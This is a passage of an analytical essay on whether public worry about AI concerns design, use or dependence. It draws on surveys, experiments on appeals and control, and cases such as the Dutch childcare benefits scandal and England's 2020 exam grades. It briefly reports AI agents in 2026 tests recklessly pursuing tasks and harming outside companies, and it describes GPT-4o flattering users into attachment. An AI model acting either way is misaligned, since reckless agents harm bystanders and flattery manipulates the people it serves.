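GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. The most common fears about AI included job losses, loss of human control over advanced systems, and misuse by bad actors. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". GZERO Media gives no percentage for that answer, so the result can't be compared with Pew's 17%.

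The worry that AI will take control is the hardest in this section to fit into the argument, because the phrase can describe two different fears. One is that AI will seize control, which calls for models that obey, and the obvious response is rules on testing and safeguards. The other is that AI will end up in control without rebelling, as in a benefits office that has no caseworkers left. Interviewers would need to ask a follow-up question to tell these fears apart.

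Interviewers can ask open questions, and software now makes such interviews cheaper. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask more than 1,200 British adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. People found AI useful for everyday work but worried about trust, control and misuse.

The participants had all chosen to chat with an AI, and YouGov says they don't represent the country. The sample is likely to be missing people who refuse to deal with machines, who would probably have had the most to say about the right to refuse. The question also invited complaints that a technology company could address, while the woman whose claim was turned down has more to say to the head of the benefits office.

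### What AI researchers wrote

Researchers at University College London have published the most detailed set of coded answers, though these come from experts, whose opinions are no substitute for the public's. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a survey of 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI or related subjects. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

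The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%), but none dominated. Only 3.4% wrote about existential risk, the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe such as human extinction, although another 4% worried about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control.

Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Poor performance, bias, unexplained decisions and problems of alignment and control add up to about 16% at most. This supports the argument's claim about use, but safeguards against malicious use, such as refusing to help a fraudster, are part of a product's design. If malicious use counted as a design problem, concerns about design would outnumber concerns about use.

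AI researchers also have a reason to blame users, because doing so reduces their own responsibility. Karanam, the survey's main coder, points out that the emphasis on use matches recent calls by technology optimists to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. But self-interest can't fully explain this emphasis, because two thirds of respondents agreed that creators of AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects.

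The same survey allows a rare comparison between answers chosen from a list and answers in people's own words. When O’Donovan and colleagues gave the researchers a list of possible harms, the three most common choices were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Misinformation was also common in the free-text answers, but only 4.0% wrote about privacy, 1.1% about training data, 1.2% about security and 0.9% about fraud.

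One explanation for the low figures in open answers is that the free-text question asked for a single worry. A researcher who would tick "use of data without consent" on a list might write about something else if allowed only one. A worry can be very common without being many people's first, so the low figures don't show that people are indifferent.

The sample has other limits. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, and about three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. AI has also changed a great deal since mid-2024. Researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment, so those worries may be more common now if more researchers have come to expect it.

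### One set of fears, counted four ways

A study of the American public shows how much the findings depend on how researchers code the answers. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues recruited 330 people who matched the US population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants first described AI as they would to a friend, a warm-up question borrowed from *"Scary Robots"* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's early survey of British hopes and fears about AI. They then typed their own fears and hopes into a website, which showed them the opinions of 100 prominent people in AI only afterwards.

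Software grouped similar sentences, and two researchers checked the groups and sorted the fears into themes. They kept themes that at least ten participants mentioned, which left 12 themes with 493 mentions in total.

Moreira and colleagues did not divide these fears into design, use and dependence, but a supporter of the argument might do it like this:

| Group | Fears, with number of mentions | Total | Share |
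|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AI becoming uncontrollable 49; lack of transparency 27; bias 26; AI gaining consciousness 19 | 121 | 25% |
| Use | Fewer jobs 144; irresponsible use 66; misinformation 55; loss of privacy 17; global conflict 17 | 299 | 61% |
| Dependence | Less inventive thinking 42; overreliance 20; weaker social ties 11 | 73 | 15% |

On this count, a clear majority of worries are about use alone, and three quarters are about either use or dependence. That would strongly support the claim that most public concern is about use, dependence and control.

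Nearly half of the "use" group is fears about jobs. There is a good case for including them, because employers decide whether to replace their staff, and a more reliable system makes replacing them easier. One participant expected companies to prefer AI because it needs no health insurance or time off. The case against is that people worried about losing work to machines long before AI. Someone with this fear may have no opinion on who should control AI or whether anyone should be able to refuse it.

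How to classify fears about misinformation and privacy is just as debatable. A person who spreads a fake video chose to misuse a tool, but the supplier could have marked the video as AI-generated or blocked imitations of real people. A supplier can also build a chatbot that stores less personal data. A coder could reasonably put both fears under design by the rough test used for the benefits office, which is whether the supplier could fix the problem alone.

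| Way of counting | Design | Use | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 25% | 61% | 15% |
| Without jobs | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| With misinformation and privacy under design | 39% | 46% | 15% |
| With both changes | 55% | 24% | 21% |

Design's share goes from a quarter of the total to more than half, although the participants' answers are the same in every row. A coder could also shift the figures toward use by counting lack of transparency and bias there, because an office chooses whether to rely on a system that gives no reasons or treats groups unequally. Moving them from the design group in the first table would raise the share for use to 71%.

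So this study can't establish that *most* concern is about use. It better supports the weaker claim that much of the concern is about something other than design. Even with both changes, which favour design, use and dependence together account for 45% of mentions.

It is useful to check whether a finding about public opinion holds when the method changes. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with different wordings. The percentages varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when there is one, but in every survey more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one. The claim that most concern is about how AI is used does not hold here when the method changes.

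A study's summary can give a different impression from its figures. Moreira and colleagues say in their abstract that the public fears AI getting out of control, but that fear had 49 mentions, while reduced employment had almost three times as many.

### What "misuse" means

These recounts moved whole themes from one group to another, but a single theme can contain very different worries. "Irresponsible use" in the study by Moreira and colleagues covers criminals, unauthorised surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, energy consumption and copyright. It would therefore include both a complaint about a city that spies on benefit claimants and a complaint about a data centre's electricity use, although only the first has much to do with a power imbalance.

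The categories in the London survey have the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public, but their example answer includes "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". A reader of the definition will think of fraud, but the respondent was also worried about powerful organisations. Coders could assign an answer to up to three categories, which helps, but the published totals don't show which worries people mentioned together.

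Answers are often too short to interpret. Karanam found that few of the researchers who worried about misuse described a specific case. One wrote only that AI is a powerful tool "which can be misused in the wrong hands". This could mean a teenager making fake nude images, an employer or a government. Safeguards in the product might stop the teenager, but they would do far less against a government that runs its own system.

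Longer answers bring a different difficulty, because one sentence can contain several worries. A healthcare worker told Moreira and colleagues that AI might not diagnose patients correctly and that staff would be liable for its mistakes. This answer combines a worry about accuracy with one about who takes the blame. A more accurate system would reduce both problems, but the hospital could still blame staff when the system failed.

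Researchers can reduce careless mistakes by having two people code the same answers separately and compare the results. That would not settle whether job losses belong under "use", because two coders who had agreed on a rule beforehand would agree on every answer, and a critic with a different rule would still get a different total. O'Donovan and colleagues also tried software that finds topics automatically, but it did not help, so they coded the answers by hand. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories.

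Participants can also do some of the sorting themselves. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise in which people could add their own statements about AI and vote on other people's. *How the World Lives with AI*, also from the Project, describes seven later rounds of discussion with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Voting shows how many people agree with a statement, which a coder would otherwise have to infer. But voters can read the same words differently, so a popular statement about "control" would be nearly as ambiguous as a popular answer in a poll.

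### Appeals, refusal and a say

The claimant's own complaints are almost absent from these results. None of the 12 themes in the American study is about appeals, the right to refuse AI or a say over its adoption. Some participants may have mentioned these issues, but the table lists only themes raised by at least ten people, and a few such answers could have been counted under "irresponsible use". In the London survey, 1.9% of AI researchers worried most about a lack of human oversight in decisions, and only 0.1%, a handful of people, about the lack of public involvement.

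Moreira and colleagues also showed participants pairs of statements taken from the prominent people's hopes and fears, and asked them to imagine looking back from ten years in the future and choose which of the two they wished society had spent money on. Of the 40 statements, avoiding AI that operates without human oversight ranked third, and preventing AI from centralising power in a few hands ranked ninth. Promoting inclusive and democratic AI development ranked 33rd, and including more young people on advisory boards ranked 36th.

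Each participant voted on ten pairs, so the average statement appeared at most about 165 times. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but the gap between third and 33rd is probably real. These Americans seem to have wanted someone to keep AI in check without being especially keen to take part themselves. That fits the wish for human control in other American polls, and it counts against the view that people mainly want public participation.

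Open questions are also a poor way to find out what people think about appeals. They pick up what is already on people's minds, and someone who has never had a claim turned down has little reason to think about how to challenge a refusal. None of these studies set out to recruit people who had been turned down by an AI system.

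## Experiments: what changes people's sense of control

Few people bring up appeals or refusal unprompted, but they might still mind losing them. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read about an office that allows appeals or one that doesn't. In such experiments, people feel less in control when they read that a government can't manage without AI, but reading about an opaque system reduces their sense of control to a similar degree. Job seekers value a right of appeal about as much whether a hiring system makes more mistakes or fewer, but a large cut in errors sways them about as much as involving a human.

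### Five versions of the same office

Wuttke and colleagues tested whether the three problems in their theory, dependency, contestability and assessability, affect how people feel about government. They recruited 1,201 people from a UK online panel, in proportions that resembled the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three descriptions in random order, one each about tax, welfare benefits and bail. For each description, the researchers chose one of five versions at random:

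- Human officials do the work, slowly and inconsistently.
- An AI system does the work or advises on it, and the text mentions only benefits, such as speed and consistency.
- The text adds to these benefits that the government can no longer manage without the system (dependency).
- It adds instead that people can hardly challenge the system's decisions (contestability).
- It adds instead that nobody can see how the system decides (assessability).

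After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control from 1 to 7. One of the two statements about control was that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control".

| Version | Trust in government | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
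| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The second row supports step 3 of the argument, that safe design does not remove every cause of concern. These participants read nothing bad about the AI system and trusted the government more, yet they felt less in control. A government that looked only at trust would consider its new system a success and miss the loss of control.

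One reason may be that people seem to infer some dependence on AI from its success alone, which fits what Wuttke and colleagues call "failure by success". In a pre-test with 301 other people, participants who had read only about AI's benefits agreed more strongly that the government could no longer function effectively without it. The increase was 0.81 points, about half the 1.57-point increase among people whose text described the dependency in detail.

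Each of the three problems lowered trust below its level with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of participants who read about these problems then wanted less AI in government. They had just imagined a country in which AI processed every tax return or benefits application, so they may have meant less AI than that, not less than Britain has now. Among people who read about human officials, 45% wanted more AI.

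### What the added paragraphs contained

The three problems had nearly equal effects, so the experiment doesn't rank dependence above opacity. People who read about an opaque system felt about as little in control as people who read about a government that couldn't do without an AI system. This matters for the argument because opacity is largely a matter of design, and a supplier could fix much of it alone by building a system that gives reasons.

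Even the opacity paragraph covered more than design. It described a manufacturer that refused to reveal how it had trained the system, and critics who suspected the system of treating some groups unfairly. A reader could have reacted to the secrecy, the possible bias or the missing reasons.

The dependency paragraph for welfare also mixed dependency with faults in the system. In it, the agency had laid off many officials, the system had made systematic errors with self-employed applicants, and experts warned of a "dangerous dependency". Because a system that makes systematic errors isn't safe, responses to this paragraph show how people react to being stuck with a faulty system, while the argument is about being stuck with a good one.

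All three paragraphs were also bad news, and any bad news may make people gloomier about their government. Wuttke and colleagues had no group that read bad news unrelated to AI, for example that the agency's new headquarters had cost twice as much as planned. If such a paragraph had raised the sense of lost control from 4.50 to 5.00, more than half of the apparent effect of dependency would have had nothing to do with AI. The wording may also have added to the effect in the tax version, where the paragraph about contestability mentioned "an anonymous machine" and participants then rated a statement about "anonymous forces".

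The welfare results, which matter most for the claimant, are weaker, although Wuttke and colleagues describe their results as robust across tax, welfare and bail. In welfare, dependency and poor contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20 points compared with human officials, too little to rule out chance. The benefits-only text raised the sense of lost control by 0.23 points, which also narrowly missed statistical significance. Each person read only one text about welfare, so these estimates are less precise than the overall ones. The three problems still clearly increased the sense of lost control in welfare, by 1.14 to 1.34 points.

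Participants trusted a government with a human welfare office only slightly more than one that depended on AI. The difference may have been small because the human officials often took four to six weeks to process a standard application, sometimes overlooked documents, and caused hardship with their delays.

Just mentioning human failings can make AI look better. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries about discrimination in public-sector hiring. Half the participants judged the risk from human recruiters before the risk from AI, and the other half judged AI first. Those who considered human bias first saw AI as less problematic. So the comparison with human officials depends on how well those officials do their jobs, and an experiment in which the office had competent caseworkers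 might have found a larger loss of trust.

### Promises of safeguards

None of the five versions described a system that an inspector had certified as safe. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two experiments in Belgium that came closer. All participants read about three federal projects that used AI to spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones. They also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and data security.

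Some participants then read about safeguards modelled on the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. In the first experiment, these included supervision by data lawyers and a rule that the AI's decisions must be fully explainable. In the second, they included checks for discrimination, tamper-proof records of who had looked at the data, and civil servants who evaluated every result before making the final decision.

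The safeguards made little difference to trust or support. People's existing attitudes, such as trust in government and worries about privacy, predicted their answers far better. One participant already had a reason for distrust: "benefits were withheld from me because the computer had accidentally switched a date". Kleizen and colleagues suggest that safeguards may be most useful for preventing such failures, which people remember when they judge later projects. In their review, Biały and colleagues conclude that governments need long-term strategies to build trust in AI projects.

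These results suggest that a government can't remove public concern just by announcing that its AI meets the EU's standards. Promising that civil servants would have the final say made little difference either, so the results don't show that people wanted human control instead. Kleizen and colleagues measured trust and support rather than a sense of control. Years without a scandal may also reassure people who aren't reassured by a promise on a screen.

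*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study that found certification labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence that they did. One explanation is that a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, since people already accept a system they trust and dismiss a label on one they don't. People may also overestimate how much certificates affect them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated financial advice called professional designations or certification very important when choosing an adviser.

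### Fewer errors or more control

Surveys rarely make people choose between accuracy and control. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) gave 1,919 American job seekers that choice in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems' features varied independently and at random, so a system with many errors might offer an appeal while a more accurate one did not.

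The table shows how much each change raised the chance that a participant chose a system.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes decisions instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| A human re-examines a rejection on request (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start (opt-out) | 12.9 |
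| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Cutting errors had as large an effect as any other change, which counts against the strong claim that people care about control *instead of* accuracy. But the options to appeal and to opt out each made a system more attractive whatever its error rate, which supports the weaker claim that safety isn't enough. The bias audit, the item most like a safety certificate, added the least, although it covers only unequal treatment and not overall accuracy.

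The experiment also tested why people want an appeal. If they want it only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more of them. A system that wrongly rejects 30 qualified applicants in 100 makes three times as many such mistakes as one that rejects 10. Wang and colleagues decided in advance to treat a change of up to five percentage points in the value of an appeal as negligible. The change was small enough to pass even a stricter three-point test. The same was true of the opt-out, and the bias audit passed the five-point test.

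On one reading, people value being able to contest decisions for its own sake, much as Pettit's theory of domination would suggest. But Wang and colleagues point out that applicants may doubt that appeals work well at a company whose system makes many mistakes, or may infer from the offer of an appeal that the system is better than its stated error rate. Either belief could hide a desire for appeals as a way to correct errors.

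Even the best system in the experiment was not very safe, since it wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten. If that rate were one in a thousand, people might no longer value an appeal. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people valued being able to understand an AI system's decisions however accurate it was, but less so as accuracy rose.

The job seekers' interest in appeals also seems to contradict Dong and colleagues' welfare experiment, in which mentioning an appeal changed preferences very little. Each participant in that experiment either read about an appeal or didn't, while the job seekers saw "Available" and "Not available" side by side. People may not notice that an appeal is missing until they see a system that has one. The job seekers were also judging a process they might soon go through themselves. And they gave up nothing by choosing these features, whereas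 a real appeal takes time and may fail.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which being able to contest a decision made it seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. The job seekers read about a human who decides, whereas an overseer may only supervise. This difference might help explain why people in the survey by Lima and colleagues rated human oversight lowest. Yet the job seekers paid little attention to what the human did. They preferred, by just three percentage points, a human who decided on every application to one who never saw those the AI had rejected.

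Performance mattered more in other experiments on human involvement. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 Americans choose between a human, either a judge or a bank manager, and an algorithm that did the same job. Their choices depended most on how many released defendants went on to commit crimes and how many borrowers defaulted. When performance was equal, people preferred humans on average, though they disagreed widely.

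Fairness between racial groups had the least influence. On average, participants valued removing a 20-point gap between white and minority defendants' rates of mistaken detention about as much as cutting both rates by three points. So even within design, people don't care equally about everything a regulator might test.

The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* reports on a British study of AI in public services by Laszlo Horvath and colleagues. Human involvement increased acceptance in that study too, but cost and accuracy mattered more. In both these studies, participants mostly judged decisions about other people. Wang and colleagues' participants chose a system for themselves, which may be why they gave human involvement as much weight as a large cut in errors.

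### Safety or public authority

Experiments can also ask people to compare rules instead of systems. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or technology companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

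Safety had the largest effect. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between government and company authority. For AI at work, people had no clear preference between governments and companies, and Brazilians slightly preferred companies overall. These results count against the view that the public worries mainly about who is in charge.

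However, this experiment compared safety with innovation, and never with a right to refuse or appeal. Lundgren and Tallberg also varied who would make the rules rather than who would use the AI. A worker might not care whether a ministry or an industry body regulates hiring software, but care a lot about whether her own employer uses it.

### News about extinction and news about jobs

Some critics think that warnings about AI wiping out humanity draw attention away from harms it is already causing. If they are right, publicity about the safety of advanced models might make people worry less about how employers and governments use AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim at the University of Zurich in three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the US and UK (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

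Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much impact they would have.

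The headlines about existential risk led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group in that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

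This is good evidence that people can worry about existential and immediate risks at once, and that safety campaigners needn't fear making the public indifferent to present harms. But Hoes and Gilardi counted bias, misinformation and job losses together as immediate risks, so the results don't separate worries about design from worries about use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that concern about existential risk could still distract institutions, for example when they decide which research to fund or what to regulate. Showing headlines to individuals can't test whether that happens.

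Job losses are a clearer example of a worry that better models wouldn't remove. In *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026) first analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI replaces human work rather than creating it. The researchers then ran experiments with 1,202 people in the UK and 1,200 in the US, who read about either a future in which AI replaces human labour or one in which it creates jobs.

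The people who read about replacement reported less trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future developments in AI. The study compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, so the gloomy text may have lowered trust, the hopeful one may have raised it, or both. The University of Vienna notes that the research didn't examine the psychological reasons for the effect. Perhaps people see mass replacement as something that companies decide and politicians fail to prevent.

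The finding also casts doubt on part of the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues. Their dependency paragraphs for tax and welfare mentioned lay-offs, which might have reduced trust in government even if the agency could still manage without AI.

Campaigners have drawn a more hopeful conclusion about messages on jobs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Despite the apparent conflict, their result and the one from Vienna and Munich could both hold, because the studies made different comparisons. News of job losses could move people to act more than news of extinction does, but less than news of job creation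 does.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied certified safety, the identity of the deployer and people's rights independently. Wang and colleagues varied errors and rights but not the employer. Bansak and Paulson used courts deciding about jail and banks deciding about loans, so the task changed along with the deployer. A better experiment would vary the deployer while keeping the task the same.

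The benefits office would be a suitable setting. Every participant would read that an AI system decides claims within three days and that the number of caseworkers has stayed the same, so that nobody reacts to lay-offs. Four features would vary independently:

- **Safety.** The system wrongly rejects one eligible claimant in a hundred and has a certificate from an independent inspector, has the same error rate but no certificate, or wrongly rejects ten in a hundred and has no certificate.
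- **Deployer.** The city runs the office itself, or a company runs it and keeps part of any money it saves.
- **Opt-out.** Claimants can or can't ask for an official to decide from the start.
- **Appeal.** Claimants can or can't appeal to an official who has the power to overturn the decision.

This makes 24 versions. The uncertified system with the low error rate separates the effect of the certificate from that of accuracy. One extra group would read unrelated bad news about the office, and another would read about officials who are as fast and accurate as the best AI system. Half the participants would judge a single version and half would compare two, which would show whether people notice that there is no way to appeal only when they also see a version that has one.

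Researchers should mainly ask participants how worried they would be if the office handled their own claim this way. Asking only about their sense of control would be nearly circular, because an appeal is a form of control. Researchers could ask about sense of control afterwards to see whether it explains the worry.

People may want a way to appeal a system's decisions because systems make mistakes, in which case they will hardly miss it once a system is safe. Alternatively, not being able to appeal may worry them in its own right, even when the system is safe. This table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for worry on a scale from 1 to 7.

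| Version | If people want appeals only to correct errors | If lacking an appeal is a separate worry |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors, no appeal | 6 | 6 |
| Many errors, appeal | 5 | 5 |
| Certified safe, no appeal | 3 | 4 |
| Certified safe, appeal | 3 | 3 |

The last two rows are the decisive test of the claim that safe design leaves worries about control in place. That claim would be hard to defend if worry about a certified system were equally low with and without an appeal, and the opt-out and the deployer made no difference either. If a clear gap remains, safety rules alone would leave some worry unaddressed.

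The first view also predicts that a certificate will largely close the gap between the city and the profit-making company, because both would use the same safe system. The second predicts that people will keep distrusting the company, as the insurer's customer does in Paaßen and colleagues' example.

Even in the right-hand column, safety reduces worry by two points, while an appeal reduces it by only one. The results would support the complaint that regulators have their priorities backwards only if the rights or the choice of deployer reduced worry more than safety does.

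Existing results give some reason to expect a gap, because the job seekers valued appeals as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%. I am not confident about its size, since nobody in that experiment judged a system that was nearly always right. The participants should include many benefit claimants, because Dong and colleagues found that other people misjudge what claimants will accept. Some of these claimants should already have had a claim rejected.

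## Cases: what went wrong when systems were in use

People in the experiments imagined a decision about themselves or someone else. In real cases, people lost money, university places or something they had come to rely on, and many protested. But real cases are harder to interpret, because a faulty model, harsh rules and no way to appeal often occur together, and nobody can rerun events with one of them removed.

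| Case | Failure in design | Failure in use | Who could not object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | Nationality counted as a sign of risk | Officials reclaimed a whole year's money over small errors | Parents who did not know about the model and lost in court |
| English exam grades, 2020 | A school's past results limited its pupils' grades | Ministers put steady national results first | Pupils, who could not appeal for themselves |
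| GPT-4o, 2025–26 | A model that encouraged attachment | OpenAI withdrew it without notice | Users, who had no right to keep it |
| AI agents under test, 2026 | Models that pursued their tasks recklessly | Companies ran tests with poor isolation | Outside companies that had no part in the tests |

All four cases are well known because they became scandals, so they can't show how often AI systems fail or which kind of failure is most common. Journalists can find the victims of a model that wrongly accuses thousands of people, but they rarely cover an accurate system that nobody can refuse, so a list of scandals probably overrepresents design failures. Protests are also an imperfect guide to opinion, since they show what the angriest people said and leave out everyone who stayed at home.

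### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and checks their claims afterwards. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk classification model that the authority used to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials then looked more closely at the applications with high scores. According to DutchNews.nl (2021), one of the model's categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no".

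That was a design fault. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the authority was up to twice as likely, on average, to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). This figure covers the authority's whole approach to fraud, so the model may account for only part of the difference.

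An official reviewed each high-scoring file before the family lost any money, but the model provided no reason for the score. If the review found a mistake, the authority usually reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share could have to repay all €10,000. Parents whom the authority accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan.

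Amnesty International reports that tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused of fraud. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The parents had a right of appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Appealing to an independent person was little use while that person applied the same rule. Parents who asked for their files also often received pages of blacked-out text. The case suggests that a right of appeal is not enough to protect benefits claimants.

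One parent's story also shows how much harm the authority could do without the model. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes Chermaine Leysner, who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her childcare allowance going back to 2008. The authority started using the model only in 2013, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI, so the model can't have caused that first demand.

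Parents protested mainly about the debts, the accusation of fraud and the officials who would not listen. They could hardly protest about the model, because the public did not learn of it until 2019, according to Politico. Once people knew, racial profiling became central to the scandal and was the focus of Amnesty International's campaign. The case is therefore evidence that people objected to both the way the authority used its power and the algorithm's bias.

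The AI Act's design duties would probably have helped. A provider has to check its data for bias, and that check should rule out a model that uses citizenship as a yes-or-no input. But the tax authority had its own system, so it would probably have been both provider and deployer and assessed its own work.

Making the model fair would not have changed the repayment rule. Even if it had selected only families who had really made mistakes, in equal proportions from every background, those families would still have lost a year's allowance over a few hundred euros. Politico reported that critics expected the draft AI Act to fail people in the same position. The final Act added a right to an explanation, which might have exposed the problem earlier but would not have cancelled anyone's debt.

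The argument over such profiling continues in the Netherlands. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and teachers' predictions tend to be generous. For most classes, Ofqual therefore left the predicted grades out of its model and kept only the rankings.

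The model started with a school's recent grades in the subject, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier exam results, and assigned them in rank order. Suppose no pupil at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics and about one in 20 had failed. The best physics pupil in the class of 2020 might then be unable to get the top grade, however good she was, and the pupil ranked last out of 20 might fail even if the teacher had predicted a C.

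On 13 August, pupils learned that the model had set almost 40% of A-level grades lower than their teachers had predicted. These grades decide university places. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades because a few past results are a poor guide to new ones. Small classes are more common in private schools, so this reasonable statistical choice favoured pupils who already had advantages.

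It is harder to say whether the model was inaccurate, because nobody sat the exams and there were no correct grades to compare with. When Ofqual tested it on the 2019 exams, the model gave a large share of pupils a different grade from the one they had earned. Yet national results in 2020 were close to those of 2019, as ministers had asked. A model can produce the intended national results while giving many pupils the wrong grades. The government chose to put the national figures first, and a software supplier could not have reversed that decision.

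Pupils could not appeal for themselves, and their schools could appeal only on narrow grounds, such as an error in the data. Two days after the results, Ofqual published new rules that would have let schools use mock exams in an appeal, but withdrew them within hours. The Royal Statistical Society had offered two outside specialists in the spring, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that the Society found too restrictive.

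Protesters outside the Department for Education chanted "fuck the algorithm", which sounds like a complaint about design. Many also objected to being graded on other people's results, a complaint partly about errors and partly about the basis of the decision. A model that perfectly predicted every pupil's likely exam grade would have removed the errors, but some pupils would presumably still have wanted to earn the grade themselves.

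The government gave in on 17 August and let pupils have either the teacher's grade or the model's, whichever was higher. Nobody's grade went down under the new arrangement, and about 38% of A-level entries received one of the top two grades, compared with about 25% in 2019. The protests soon faded, but pupils may have stopped because their grades improved, so this doesn't show that they preferred human judgement.

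The AI Act does not apply in England, and might not have covered Ofqual's model even in an EU country. Systems that assess pupils are on the Act's high-risk list, but the model was a fairly simple statistical procedure, and lawyers could dispute whether it counts as AI. If it did, the Act's duties on testing and bias might have revealed the effect of small classes before results day, but ministers would still have had to decide whether holding down the national average justified an unfair grade for a particular pupil.

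How quickly a government corrects its system seems to depend a good deal on who is complaining. English pupils waited four days for a remedy while Dutch parents waited years, even though the harm to the Dutch families was generally much worse. Hundreds of thousands of English pupils got their results on the same morning, and they had the support of articulate parents from every social class. The Dutch letters arrived one household at a time, often to poor or immigrant families, and a parent might well have assumed that the mistake was her own.

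### When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When OpenAI released its GPT-5 model in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Some users had written with GPT-4o every day for a year, and some thought of it as a friend. Their complaints led OpenAI to bring the model back for paying customers within days. In February 2026 the company retired it from ChatGPT again, this time with two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people.

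Users were upset because GPT-4o, a product they depended on, was gone, and a more accurate successor did not make up for the loss. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of dependence causing distress without any error.

Design still played a part in the dependence. Some of the warmth that people missed may have come from the same tendency to flatter that had led OpenAI to withdraw an earlier update. Families in the United States have also sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with the model contributed to suicides. A company could therefore have good safety reasons to retire such a model and still cause real distress by taking away what people depended on. This differs from the benefits office, where safe design merely fails to remove dependence.

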